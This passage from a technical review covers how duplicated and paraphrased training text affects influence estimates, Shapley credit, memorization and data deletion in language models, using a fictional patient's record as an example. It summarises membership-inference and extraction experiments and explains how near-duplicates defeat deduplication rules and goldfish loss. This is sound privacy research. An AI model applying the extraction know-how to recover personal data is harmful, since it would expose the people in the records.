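Koh and colleagues' theory covers removing identical copies. For certain linear classifiers, the actual effect on a test prediction is the predicted effect multiplied by a factor of at least 1. The factor is at most one plus the data's greatest curvature divided by the penalty's curvature. In the one-parameter case that limit is $1+10/2=6$, which the five copies reach exactly. The factor is large when few of the remaining examples constrain the model in the same direction as the removed ones. On synthetic data, Koh and colleagues made the factor vary so much between groups that predicted and actual effects were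 barely correlated.

This is a problem for predicting the effect of deleting a whole cluster, because such a deletion is meant to leave no similar examples behind. Most of the groups in the 2019 experiments were broader than a single cluster, and the remaining data probably still contained many examples like the removed ones.

Papers on redundancy can seem to disagree about whether summing the influence of individual copies overestimates or underestimates their joint effect, because the direction of the error depends on whether one adds or removes examples. Suppose there are five copies. Adding the first to an empty training set moves the fit by 0.5, and five times that is 2.5, three times the true joint effect of 0.833. Measuring the effect of removing each copy on its own from the full set, then summing the results, underestimates the joint effect.

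### Interaction-aware influence

Heo and colleagues keep the first approximation and improve the second. They let the loss on $y$ curve, which adds a term to the estimate for a group $S$:

$$I(S,y)\approx\frac{1}{N}\nabla\ell(y)^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_y\,u_S.$$

Here $u_x=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(x)$ is the direction in which removing $x$ shifts the parameters, $u_S$ is the sum of $u_x$ over the group, and $H_y$ is the Hessian of the loss on $y$. The new term expands into one contribution, $u_x^{\top}H_y\,u_{x'}$, for every pair of examples. The contribution is positive if the loss on $y$ curves upwards and both removals shift the parameters in similar directions. For classifiers, pairs of similar examples tend to contribute positively if their labels match and negatively if they differ.

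The team tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. For each combination, they formed 50 groups of training examples and retrained the model without each group in turn. Each group consisted of a random example and the 399 others for which the model's outputs were most similar (99 for the smallest dataset). Adding the interaction term improved the estimate's rank correlation with the retraining results in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. Without the term, the correlation was strong on handwritten digits but close to zero in the harder cases, so the encouraging results of 2019 don't carry over reliably to neural networks.

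The interaction term improves the ranking of groups but does not make the estimated sizes of their effects accurate. If the quantity of interest in the five-copy case is $\theta$ itself, it has no curvature, so the interaction term is zero and the estimate stays at 0.139. If the quantity is the squared error on one of the copies, removing all five raises it by 0.972. The first-order estimate of that increase is 0.046, and the interaction term brings it to 0.066. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the predicted shift in the parameter, which the method does not change.

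One could instead extend the estimate of that shift to second order. In the five-copy case, this would raise the predicted drop in the fit from 0.139 to 0.255, which is still far too low. Heo and colleagues also found an earlier correction of this type unstable. When they added it to their own estimate, the results either changed little or became substantially worse.

Their language-model experiment tested data selection, not deletion. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. The interaction term penalises a candidate that resembles examples already chosen. Average scores were 66.9 with the term, 57.3 with ordinary summed influence and 63.0 with random selection. The gap was wider on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the model scored 52.7 with the term, 19.4 without it and 46.8 with random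 selection. Picking the examples with the highest individual influence scores seems to fill the selection with ones that teach much the same thing.

### Shapley values and payment for copies

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, handles copies differently. It averages the effect of adding an example over training subsets of every size:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

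where $n$ is the number of examples and $v(S)$ is the value of a model trained on $S$. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that two examples with the same effect on every subset must receive the same value. They also warn that an exact calculation can need up to $2^n$ trained models, so in practice researchers sample the subsets.

If $v$ is the fit in the one-parameter case, each of the five copies gets a value of $0.833/5=0.167$, which is also the average of the five drops in the table of removals. These values add up to the full group effect, unlike influence scores and leave-one-out effects.

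That makes the Shapley value attractive as a basis for paying people for data, but it rewards copying. Suppose two owners each supply one copy of an example. The fit is 0.667 and each owner earns 0.333. The first owner then submits three more copies.

| Payment rule | One copy each | First owner submits four |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each example | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.667 and 0.167 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each example | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.133 and 0.033 |
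| Shapley value of each owner's whole set | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.567 and 0.267 |

Under the first rule, the first owner's income doubles and the second owner's halves, though the fit rises only from 0.667 to 0.833. Leave-one-out payments remove the incentive to copy, but they total only 0.167, and the second owner is paid less because someone else copied. Treating each owner's whole set as one player reduces the reward for copying but doesn't remove it, because repetition changes the fit in this model.

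Paraphrases added with no intent to cheat dilute credit in the same way. If sentence A were the only source of its content, its Shapley value in this model would be 0.5. Once a developer adds four equally effective paraphrases, A's value falls to 0.167. That value is hard to use for a deletion request, because removing A now would have an effect of 0.033, while removing the whole cluster would have an effect of 0.833.

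### Memorization scores

Researchers also use leave-one-out comparisons to define memorization. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) define an image classifier's memorization of a training image as the probability that the model labels the image correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. Measuring this directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70 percent of the data, and reused them for every image, comparing the models trained with that image to those trained without it.

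On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32 percent of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Across the same models, 1,462 test images depended strongly on at least one memorized training image, and 1,298 of those depended strongly on only one. The method is good at finding these one-to-one links, but near-copies would tend to hide them.

How much they hide depends on how the subsets are drawn. Assume that any one copy is enough for the model to get an example right, that $k$ other copies exist, and that each enters a training subset independently with probability $r$. Of the models trained without the example itself, only a fraction $(1-r)^k$ also lack every copy. The memorization score shrinks to that fraction of what it would be without copies:

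| Other copies | Strict leave-one-out | 70 percent subsets | 25 percent subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 75% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.8% | 32% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |

Smaller subsets are therefore better for detecting content with a few copies, because they more often leave out the whole cluster by chance. But models trained on them learn from less data and may behave differently from the model a developer uses.

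Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the method to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a 25 percent subset of about 2.1 million documents. They scored each document by how much next-token accuracy on it improved when it was in the training subset.

In RealNews, a collection of news articles, about 38,000 documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Two notices about stock options that followed the same template but named different companies each scored 0.036, while an unusual announcement in capital letters scored 0.65.

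Zhang and colleagues intended this behaviour, because they designed the score to separate rare content from common phrases and templates. They did not intend a low value to show that a model had failed to retain a text. Measures based on what a model can reproduce usually rise with the number of copies instead.

The researchers used the same models to measure how much training articles influenced articles outside the training set. One training article had an influence of 0.378 on an identical article at a slightly different web address. A report of an ice hockey game had an influence of 0.067 on a differently worded report of the same game. For two reports of a turkey recall, one much more detailed than the other, the influence was only 0.036, although the training article's memorization score was 0.209. The researchers attribute low influence for templated texts to similar training examples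 that "split the influence".

Models of this size may transfer little between different wordings, so paraphrases could still matter in larger models even though measured influence fell for reworded news. Zhang and colleagues expected stronger models to show influence between texts that share meaning but no wording, and called for paraphrase datasets to test this.

### Repeated facts in a modern language model

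Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, varied how many differently worded documents stated the same fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on 50 invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a particular value. Each fact appeared in between 1 and 50 documents. The team then asked a question about a fact and had several attribution methods rank the training documents. If $N$ documents stated the fact, a method's score was the share of those documents that it ranked in the top $N$.

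TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, scored about 0.9 at $N = 1$ but below 0.1 at $N = 50$. EK-FAC's score fell from 0.70 to 0.45 over the same range. A random ranking would score 0.02 at every $N$, so chance doesn't explain the decline. Most of the other gradient-based methods scored poorly at every $N$.

The usual loss causes part of the problem. Once a model has learned a fact, the loss gradient nearly vanishes on the word that states it, so the rest of the document determines the score. Similarly, in the one-parameter case, extra copies bring the fit closer to 1 and shrink each copy's gradient. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, because its gradient doesn't vanish as $p$ approaches 1. They also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For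 six methods, the two changes together raised the average score by 35 to 72 percentage points.

The improved ranking finds documents that state the fact, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributes. A document can correctly rank first and still have a leave-one-out effect near zero because 49 others state the same fact. To check whether the new loss also found influential documents, the team used another benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, removing the highest-ranked documents as a group and retraining. At the largest number of removals, accuracy fell by 40 percent when TRAK used the new loss to choose the documents, and by 8 percent with the original method.

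Chance variation between training runs also makes influence harder to measure. *SCARV* (2026) examines rankings of examples in datasets with duplicates and paraphrases, mostly using simple word-based classifiers. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, rankings by loss from different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.33. Taking each example's median over five runs raised it to 0.63. Rankings based on gradients were steadier even without this step, at 0.88. Combining runs makes a score more repeatable, but it can't recover an effect that the copies hide. In the five-copy case, more runs would still give 0.033.

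### What a near-zero score leaves open

Suppose a developer gets a near-zero estimate of sentence A's influence on "Wilma Tarrant has epilepsy". The model may never have learned the diagnosis, or the rest of the cluster may be masking A's contribution. The model may also have learned the diagnosis so well that the gradient on "epilepsy" has almost vanished, which makes the estimate too low even for A alone.

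*Integrated Influence* (2025) describes the masking in terms of unique and shared information. Leaving an example out suppresses only the information unique to it, which for A is Tarrant's age. A developer who tested only the diagnosis might therefore wrongly tell her that her record had no effect on the model.

Retraining with all four sentences removed, over several seeds, would show how much the model's prediction of the diagnosis depends on them. If removing the group also had almost no effect, the developer would have better grounds for saying that these sentences didn't matter, provided that the training set contained no other copies.

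## How near-copies add up to verbatim memorization

Extra copies of a text shrink the measured influence of each copy but make a model more likely to reproduce the text word for word. Researchers first showed this for exact copies, which are easy to count. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-duplicates add to this memorization.

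### Exact copies and extraction

C4, a large collection of web text, contained one 61-word passage about wedding design 61,036 times. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 and on two versions of it with repeated text removed. They generated text from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, such tokens made up 1.9 percent of the output from the model trained on the original C4 and less than 0.2 percent of the output from each of the other two.

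Verbatim memorization grows faster than the number of copies. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested memorization more directly by giving a model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it continued with exactly the next 50 tokens. The share of texts they could extract rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of each of three factors: the number of copies, model size and prompt length. In a sample chosen to include many repeated texts, a six-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent from a 50-token prompt and 65 percent from a 450-token prompt. A failed extraction may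 therefore only mean that the prompt was too short.

Carlini and colleagues also tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. For sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, removing exact duplicates reduced the extraction rate from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. It didn't help for sequences that occurred more than about 100 times. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the filters had missed some copies, because there is more than one valid definition of a duplicate.

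Recent models differ widely in how many times a text must occur in the training data before they reproduce it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports tests with sensitive records in fine-tuning data. Gemma-2-2B reproduced 46.9 percent of the records that occurred five times and 88.1 percent of those that occurred ten times. Gemma-3 reproduced almost none at ten copies but 61.7 percent at fifty. Models differ similarly on pretraining data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the extraction rate for the model Comma rose from 0.9 percent for text that occurred once to 48.5 percent for text that occurred ten or more times, although the second group had only 26 prompts. For OLMo 3, the rate rose from 0.2 to 2.8 percent between the same two groups.

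### Measuring what one near-duplicate adds

Because models differ so much, Shilov and colleagues measured a near-duplicate's effect on memorization as a fraction of an exact copy's effect in the same model. Their main experiment had five steps.

1. They had Llama-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, write 200 passages of exactly 100 tokens each. Researchers call planted texts like these canaries.
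2. For each canary, a coin flip decided whether it would go into the training data. If so, the researchers placed ten versions of it at random points in a public-domain book. One was the exact canary and nine were near-duplicates.
3. They trained GPT-Neo 1.3B, which had already been through pretraining, on 100 such books. The books contained 8.8 million tokens, and the model saw them once.
4. They ran a membership inference attack, a test that guesses from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training set. The attack divided the trained model's loss on the original canary by Llama-2 7B's loss on it, and took a low ratio as a sign that training had included the canary. Its AUC is how often a canary from the training data looked more like a member than one that the coin flip had excluded.
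5. They repeated the training with one exact copy of each canary, then two, and so on up to ten. This gave a curve of AUC against the number of exact copies, from which they could read how many exact copies would match the AUC of the mixed set.

If that number is $\nu$, then

$$\text{exact-duplicate equivalent} = \frac{\nu-1}{10-1}.$$

The formula subtracts one from both numbers because every set already contains one exact canary. A value of 1 means a near-duplicate adds as much as an exact copy, and 0 means it adds nothing. The paper writes this quantity as ρ, but it is unrelated to the shared-meaning fraction $\rho(s)$.

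In one run, the researchers replaced ten of the 100 tokens in each near-duplicate. The resulting AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so the exact-duplicate equivalent was $5.36/9$, or about 0.60. The table gives averages over five runs with GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | AUC | Exact-duplicate equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ten exact copies) | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
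| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 |
| 100 (one exact copy) | 0.612 | 0 |

The equivalent was much more stable than the AUC. With 20 tokens replaced, three attacks gave AUCs between 0.84 and 0.88 but equivalents of 0.45 or 0.46. Changing the learning rate greatly affected the AUC but hardly affected the equivalent.

Three other models, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, gave similar results. Across all four models, the equivalent was 0.60 to 0.65 with 10 percent of the tokens replaced, and 0.13 to 0.19 with half of them replaced.

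### How many edited copies match five exact ones

A near-duplicate with 10 percent of its tokens replaced has 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy on memorization, so about eight of them have the effect of five exact copies ($5/0.65 \approx 7.7$ and $5/0.60 \approx 8.3$).

This calculation assumes that every near-duplicate adds the same amount, but the experiment measured only the combined effect of nine. It also extrapolates slightly, because the experiment always included the exact canary. If one exact copy is already in the data, replacing the other four takes between six and seven near-duplicates.

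The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what one deletion would achieve. An exact text and nine near-duplicates, each counted as 0.65 of an exact copy, have the combined effect of $1 + 9\times0.65 = 6.85$ exact copies. If the developer deletes only the exact text and retrains, the near-duplicates still have the effect of 5.85 exact copies, or 85 percent of the original total. This is an extrapolation, because Shilov and colleagues didn't train a model without the exact canary.

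Wilma Tarrant's A′, which differs from sentence A by roughly 10 percent, is a near-duplicate of this kind. The experiments used longer passages, but A′ would probably contribute a good part of what a second copy of A would contribute to the model's memorization of A.

Near-duplicates helped the models reproduce canaries as well as recognise them. Shilov and colleagues prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of each canary and scored the continuation by BLEU, which measures overlap with the true text on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the average score was 0.06 after training on one exact copy, 0.17 after training on one exact copy and nine near-duplicates with ten tokens replaced in each, and 0.31 after training on ten exact copies. The nine near-duplicates produced a little under half the improvement that nine additional exact copies did. Scores varied widely between canaries,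 and even after training on ten exact copies of each, the model reproduced only five of the 100 perfectly.

### Inserted noise and changed order

Replacing tokens removes some of the original text, so Shilov and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn a text that was complete but interrupted. They cut each canary into 20-token pieces and put random tokens between them. The exact-duplicate equivalent was 0.83 with one random token in each gap and 0.70 with ten.

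Some of that effect comes from the pieces themselves, since a model that has learned five separate pieces can predict much of the whole. When the researchers scattered the pieces independently through the training data, the equivalent was 0.48. The rest depends on the pieces appearing near each other, which apparently lets the model link them despite the noise. Shilov and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that selects which earlier tokens to use, learns to ignore the inserted ones.

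Scattered pieces of a record can also complicate deletion. If a long record survives only as quotations of about a sentence each in many unrelated documents, no single document looks like a copy of it. Together, though, the quotations could contribute nearly half as much to memorization as complete copies would.

Changing the order of tokens lowered the equivalent more than adding noise did. The researchers cut canaries into short pieces and rearranged them. When only 10 percent of token pairs had changed their relative order, the equivalent fell to about 0.53. Further shuffling had less effect. With ten-token pieces and half of all pairs reversed, the equivalent was still 0.44, compared with 0.31 when pieces of that length were scattered through the data.

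### Is the memory for wording or meaning?

Shilov and colleagues conclude that this memory is mainly syntactic, meaning that it depends on shared tokens rather than shared meaning. Their first piece of evidence compares two ways of replacing tokens in a passage. One picks each replacement at random. The other picks from the ten tokens that a fill-in-the-blank model ranks as most likely in that place, which usually keeps the passage readable. With ten tokens replaced, random choices gave an equivalent of 0.54 and likely ones gave 0.65. Replacing five more tokens, again with likely ones, reduced it to 0.52. Choosing likely tokens therefore raised the equivalent by 0.11, less than the 0.13 lost by replacing five more.

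However, a likely token may not preserve the meaning. In sentence A, "June" is as likely as "March", and "diabetes" fits almost as well as "epilepsy", so the comparison measures fluency more than meaning.

In the second test, Shilov and colleagues asked three models to reword each canary in nine ways, then trained GPT-Neo 1.3B on the canary and its paraphrases.

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Exact-duplicate equivalent | Single tokens shared with the canary | Four-token runs shared |
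|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.13 | 37 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 56 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 73 | 29 |

The paraphrases contributed much less than light edits, and the equivalent rose with the amount of shared wording. Near-duplicates with 15 random replacements, which badly garble a passage, still had a higher equivalent (0.43) than any of the paraphrases. Equivalents also hardly changed when the canaries themselves were close to nonsense and had little meaning to share.

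Shared wording doesn't seem to explain everything, though. Near-duplicates with 25 random replacements shared 88 single tokens and 33 four-token runs with the canary, more than GPT-4o's paraphrases did, but their equivalent was lower, at 0.29. Meaning may account for the difference, and so may the random tokens, which add noise that a fluent paraphrase doesn't have. Shilov and colleagues don't rule out some memory for meaning, but say it probably plays a limited role.

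Shilov and colleagues also warn that their models were small and that they studied continued pretraining, not training from scratch. Paraphrases might add more to memorization in larger models, since Kazdan and colleagues found that gradients reflect meaning more in capable models. Shilov and colleagues did compare three sizes of GPT-Neo and found similar equivalents at 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, with slightly higher ones at 125 million. But that comparison used replaced tokens, not paraphrases, and even the largest model was small.

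The attack also favours wording, because it measures how well the model predicts the canary's exact tokens, so an equivalent of 0.13 for a paraphrase doesn't mean the model learned 13 percent of the passage's content. B and C probably share too little wording with A to help a model much in reciting A, but both state that Tarrant has epilepsy.

In the university's news article, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Ntumba (2026) writes that modified or reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. The experiments support that for light edits but not for rewording. Her example is a team working on a confidential project, in which one person asks a chatbot to improve an email, another to rewrite some slides and a third to draft talking points. If those prompts share passages pasted from the same document, the results apply directly.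 If they only share a subject, the paraphrase results are more relevant, and they suggest a much weaker effect on verbatim memorization.

### Near-duplicates in a filtered dataset

Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a pretraining dataset of 627 billion tokens, to find out how common near-duplicates are in real training data. Its makers had already removed about half of the original data by comparing whole documents and dropping the near-identical ones, but passages that recur inside otherwise different documents survived.

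The researchers picked 100 sequences of 100 tokens, each of which occurred about 1,000 times exactly. They then looked for near-duplicates by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. They scanned 5 percent of the shuffled dataset and scaled up the counts. On average, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had

- about 3,000 further near-duplicates within a distance of 10;
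- about 4,000 within a distance of 14;
- more than 20,000 within a distance of 50.

Many near-copies came from templates or differed only slightly in formatting. One group consisted of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which were almost identical apart from the name and a few details. Other groups consisted of software licences and book excerpts.

These counts are for sequences that the researchers selected because they were heavily repeated. The researchers didn't expect a randomly chosen sequence to have many near-duplicates. Still, SlimPajama contains more than 700,000 sequences with at least 1,000 exact copies. The counts don't show how many near-duplicates a patient's record or a customer's email would have, and there might be none.

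Some developers also remove any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, a rule that Lee and colleagues introduced. Shilov and colleagues estimated the rule's effect by discarding every near-duplicate that shared a 50-token run with its target sequence. About 2,500 near-duplicates per sequence remained within a distance of 20, and about 6,000 within a distance of 30.

A copy of a 100-token passage can escape the rule with only two changed tokens. One change always leaves an unbroken run of at least 50 tokens, but two changes, each about a third of the way from an end, leave no run longer than 33. Judging by the results for one and five replacements, such a copy would keep roughly 80 to 90 percent of an exact copy's effect. The rule would also miss exact copies of short fine-tuning examples such as Sentence A, which has far fewer than 50 tokens.

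Shilov and colleagues checked whether near-duplicates from SlimPajama behave like their artificial ones. For 50 sequences with enough near-duplicates, a near-duplicate was equivalent to 0.71 of an exact copy at distances of 1 to 10, 0.67 at 21 to 30 and 0.32 at 41 to 50. The 0.67 is well above the 0.40 for 25 artificial replacements. One likely reason is that real edits tend to cluster and leave long stretches of text unchanged, as when a template has one slot for a name and another for a date. In a separate test on artificial canaries, cutting tokens from one end preserved more of the effect than removing the same number throughout the passage.

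The SlimPajama counts also affect how to read the older extraction studies, which related memorization in existing models to the number of exact copies. If texts with many exact copies usually have even more near-duplicates, near-duplicates probably cause some of the effect that those studies attribute to exact copies.

### What counts as having been in the training set

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes changing the definition of membership to account for near-duplicates. A sequence is a near-verbatim member of the training data if the data contains a sequence of the same length within a chosen edit distance of it. Under this definition, A would still be a near-verbatim member after it was deleted if A′ remained and the chosen distance covered the small difference between them.

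If a membership inference attack still flags A after the developer has deleted it and retrained, the retraining may still have worked, because A′ could be producing the signal. The developer would have to search for near-duplicates before drawing a conclusion. A model can also recite a text it never saw verbatim. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a model trained without any exact occurrence of 1,000 sequences could still complete a significant fraction of them, because it had seen near-duplicates or because the text was easy to predict.

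### A defence that depends on exact copies

Some developers try to prevent memorization during training instead of filtering the data. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens in each passage out of the loss so that the model is never trained to predict them there. The method decides whether to leave out a token based on the few tokens before it, so the same tokens are left out of every exact copy. Otherwise, the model would eventually learn all the tokens from different copies. *Apertus* (2025), a report on two models trained with this loss, found no verbatim memorization even of passages repeated 128 times in training.

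Near-duplicates weaken the protection because changing one word can change which of the following tokens the method hides. Suppose it hides one token in four, based on the preceding 13, and a near-duplicate has 10 percent of its tokens replaced at random. About three quarters of its tokens then have at least one replacement among the 13 before them, so the method recalculates whether to hide them. Allowing for the replaced tokens, each near-duplicate would reveal about half of the tokens hidden in the original, and nine near-duplicates together would reveal nearly all of them.

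### How memorization builds and fades

Memorization depends on when copies appear in training as well as how many there are. A model can forget a text it has memorized if training continues without it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data at controlled times. When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished one-billion-parameter model had not memorized them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the same texts over the whole run.

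Wei and colleagues also found that the same number of copies led to weaker memorization in a dataset of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. They recommend diluting sensitive text with more data. However, they had first removed documents that matched the inserted texts, so the extra data contained few additional copies. A developer who enlarges an ordinary collection may also add near-duplicates of the sensitive text.

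Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined why some texts need repetition to be memorized. They studied Pythia, a family of models with public training data and saved intermediate versions, and compared memorized sequences that occurred more than five times with those that occurred five times or fewer. Updates from the rest of the training data tended to raise the loss on the frequent sequences, so the model kept losing part of what it had learned and needed further copies to restore it. Other updates had almost no effect on average on the rare sequences, which stayed memorized without repetition. The analysis covered only 32 sequences of each kind and relied on simulated updates at the saved versions.

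Neither team tested whether near-duplicates can restore a model's memory of text it has begun to forget. Shilov and colleagues' results suggest that they can, since a lightly edited copy trains the model on most of the same tokens in the same order. If so, the timing of a near-duplicate in training could matter as much as its similarity to the original. Suppose that A appears early in pretraining and A′ appears in the fine-tuning data. Without A′, the model might have forgotten A's exact wording by the end of training. In that case, deleting A alone would change very little. Because fine-tuning comes last, there is less later training to overwrite what the model learns from it, so a developer with limited time to search for copies has reason to begin with the fine-tuning data.

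## How paraphrases carry facts and behaviour to other outputs

After deleting sentence A and retraining, a developer could test whether the new model can recite A by giving it the first half of the sentence and checking whether it writes the second half. Answering the question "Why did Wilma Tarrant stop driving?" instead requires the model to know the content of A and use it to answer a question that the training data may never have contained. A model can have either ability without the other, and paraphrases affect the two differently.

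### How varied wording ties a fact to a person

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated the two abilities using small models trained from scratch. They invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. Each person got a six-sentence biography, each sentence drawn from about 50 templates. They pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies it had seen in pretraining.

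With one biography per person, the model learned the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99 percent accuracy when given the preceding text. Yet it answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, at 33 percent. A 682-million-parameter model trained on the biographies for 1,350 passes also failed.

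Varying the biographies changed this, with the model and training settings kept the same:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random sentence order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, in five sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them, and doing both worked best.

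To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the pretrained model and trained a simple classifier to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal activations at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2 percent of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was nearly always right immediately after the person's name.

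When a biography's sentences always appear in the same order, with the name, birth date and university before the employer, the model can use any of those details to predict the employer. It may learn that someone born on a certain day who went to a certain university works at Meta. A question that gives only the name then lacks the details the model relies on. When the sentences are shuffled, the employer sometimes comes directly after the name, so the name is the only detail the model can use in every version.

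Tarrant's diagnosis comes at the end of sentence A, after her age, job, town and the date she stopped driving. A model trained only on A might produce "epilepsy" only after seeing most of those words. Sentence C mentions the illness soon after her name, so training on both sentences makes the model more likely to link her name directly to the illness. C may therefore help the model answer questions about her more than it helps the model recite A.

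However, paraphrases about other people can also make a record usable. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the model also became much better at answering questions about people with a single biography. Adding questions about half of the people to the pretraining data had a similar effect. The model answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half correctly, although each person had only one biography. A general-purpose language model is trained on text about many people in many wordings, so one copy of A may be enough for it to answer questions about Tarrant. Deleting B and C might then leave her diagnosis just as easy to obtain.

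### Reworded biographies and test questions in Hubble

The Hubble project tested paraphrases in larger models and ordinary web text. In October 2025, Wei and colleagues reported training models of one and eight billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They inserted invented biographies and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into the data. The main models' training data contained up to 256 identical copies of an inserted text. For the paraphrase runs, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a new version for each repetition, so a biography repeated 64 times appeared in 64 different wordings. The researchers then tested the models on the original wording.

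The biographies gave details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. In the easiest test, the prompt contained the whole biography except for one detail, which the model had to pick from a list of candidates. The eight-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies was right 100 percent of the time, and the one trained on paraphrases was right 89 percent of the time. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better than the main model on biographies repeated many times.

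This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation. Exact copies let a model rely on the surrounding text, and the easiest test provides that text. Paraphrases change the surrounding text but keep the name, so the model learns to rely on the name. But the benefit of paraphrases depended on model size and the type of test. The one-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases couldn't produce the details when it had to write them itself.

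On the original MMLU exam questions, by contrast, both paraphrase models did no better than guessing, even though their training data included reworded versions with the answers.

One likely reason is that every paraphrased biography kept details such as a university's name or an email address unchanged. The researchers rejected any version that didn't contain every attribute as an exact string. An MMLU item has no comparable link between a person's name and a distinctive answer. The model must produce the letter of the correct option, which means nothing without the question, so it has to recognise a reworded question by its meaning to recall the letter.

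The models' general ability probably mattered as well. An ordinary eight-billion-parameter Hubble model scored 28.0 percent on MMLU after training on 100 billion tokens and 53.9 percent after 500 billion, where guessing gives 25 percent. The paraphrase models were trained on only 100 billion tokens, so they may have learned useful content from the reworded questions without being able to apply it in a multiple-choice test. Training a paraphrase model on 500 billion tokens would have helped to check this, but Wei and colleagues didn't train one.

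A change of format can cause the same failure even when a model trains on exact copies of a question's content. Wei and colleagues also inserted questions from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to. When they inserted the questions in multiple-choice form and tested the model with fill-in-the-blank versions, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

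### Reconciling memory for wording with memory for meaning

Shilov and colleagues found that verbatim memory depends mainly on shared words, while Kazdan and colleagues found that gradients align by meaning in stronger models. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured different things in different models.

| Study | Models and training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
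| Shilov and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters; ten versions of a passage, each seen once | prediction of the passage's exact tokens | a paraphrase adds 0.13 to 0.34 of a copy's effect |
| Kazdan and colleagues | existing models of many sizes | similarity of whole-text gradients | translations become closer to the original in stronger models |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 124 million parameters; five versions, repeated many times | answers to questions | accuracy rises from 9.7% to 96.6% |
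| Wei and colleagues | one and eight billion parameters; up to 256 versions | recovery of personal details | 89%, against 100% for exact copies, but better with only a name |

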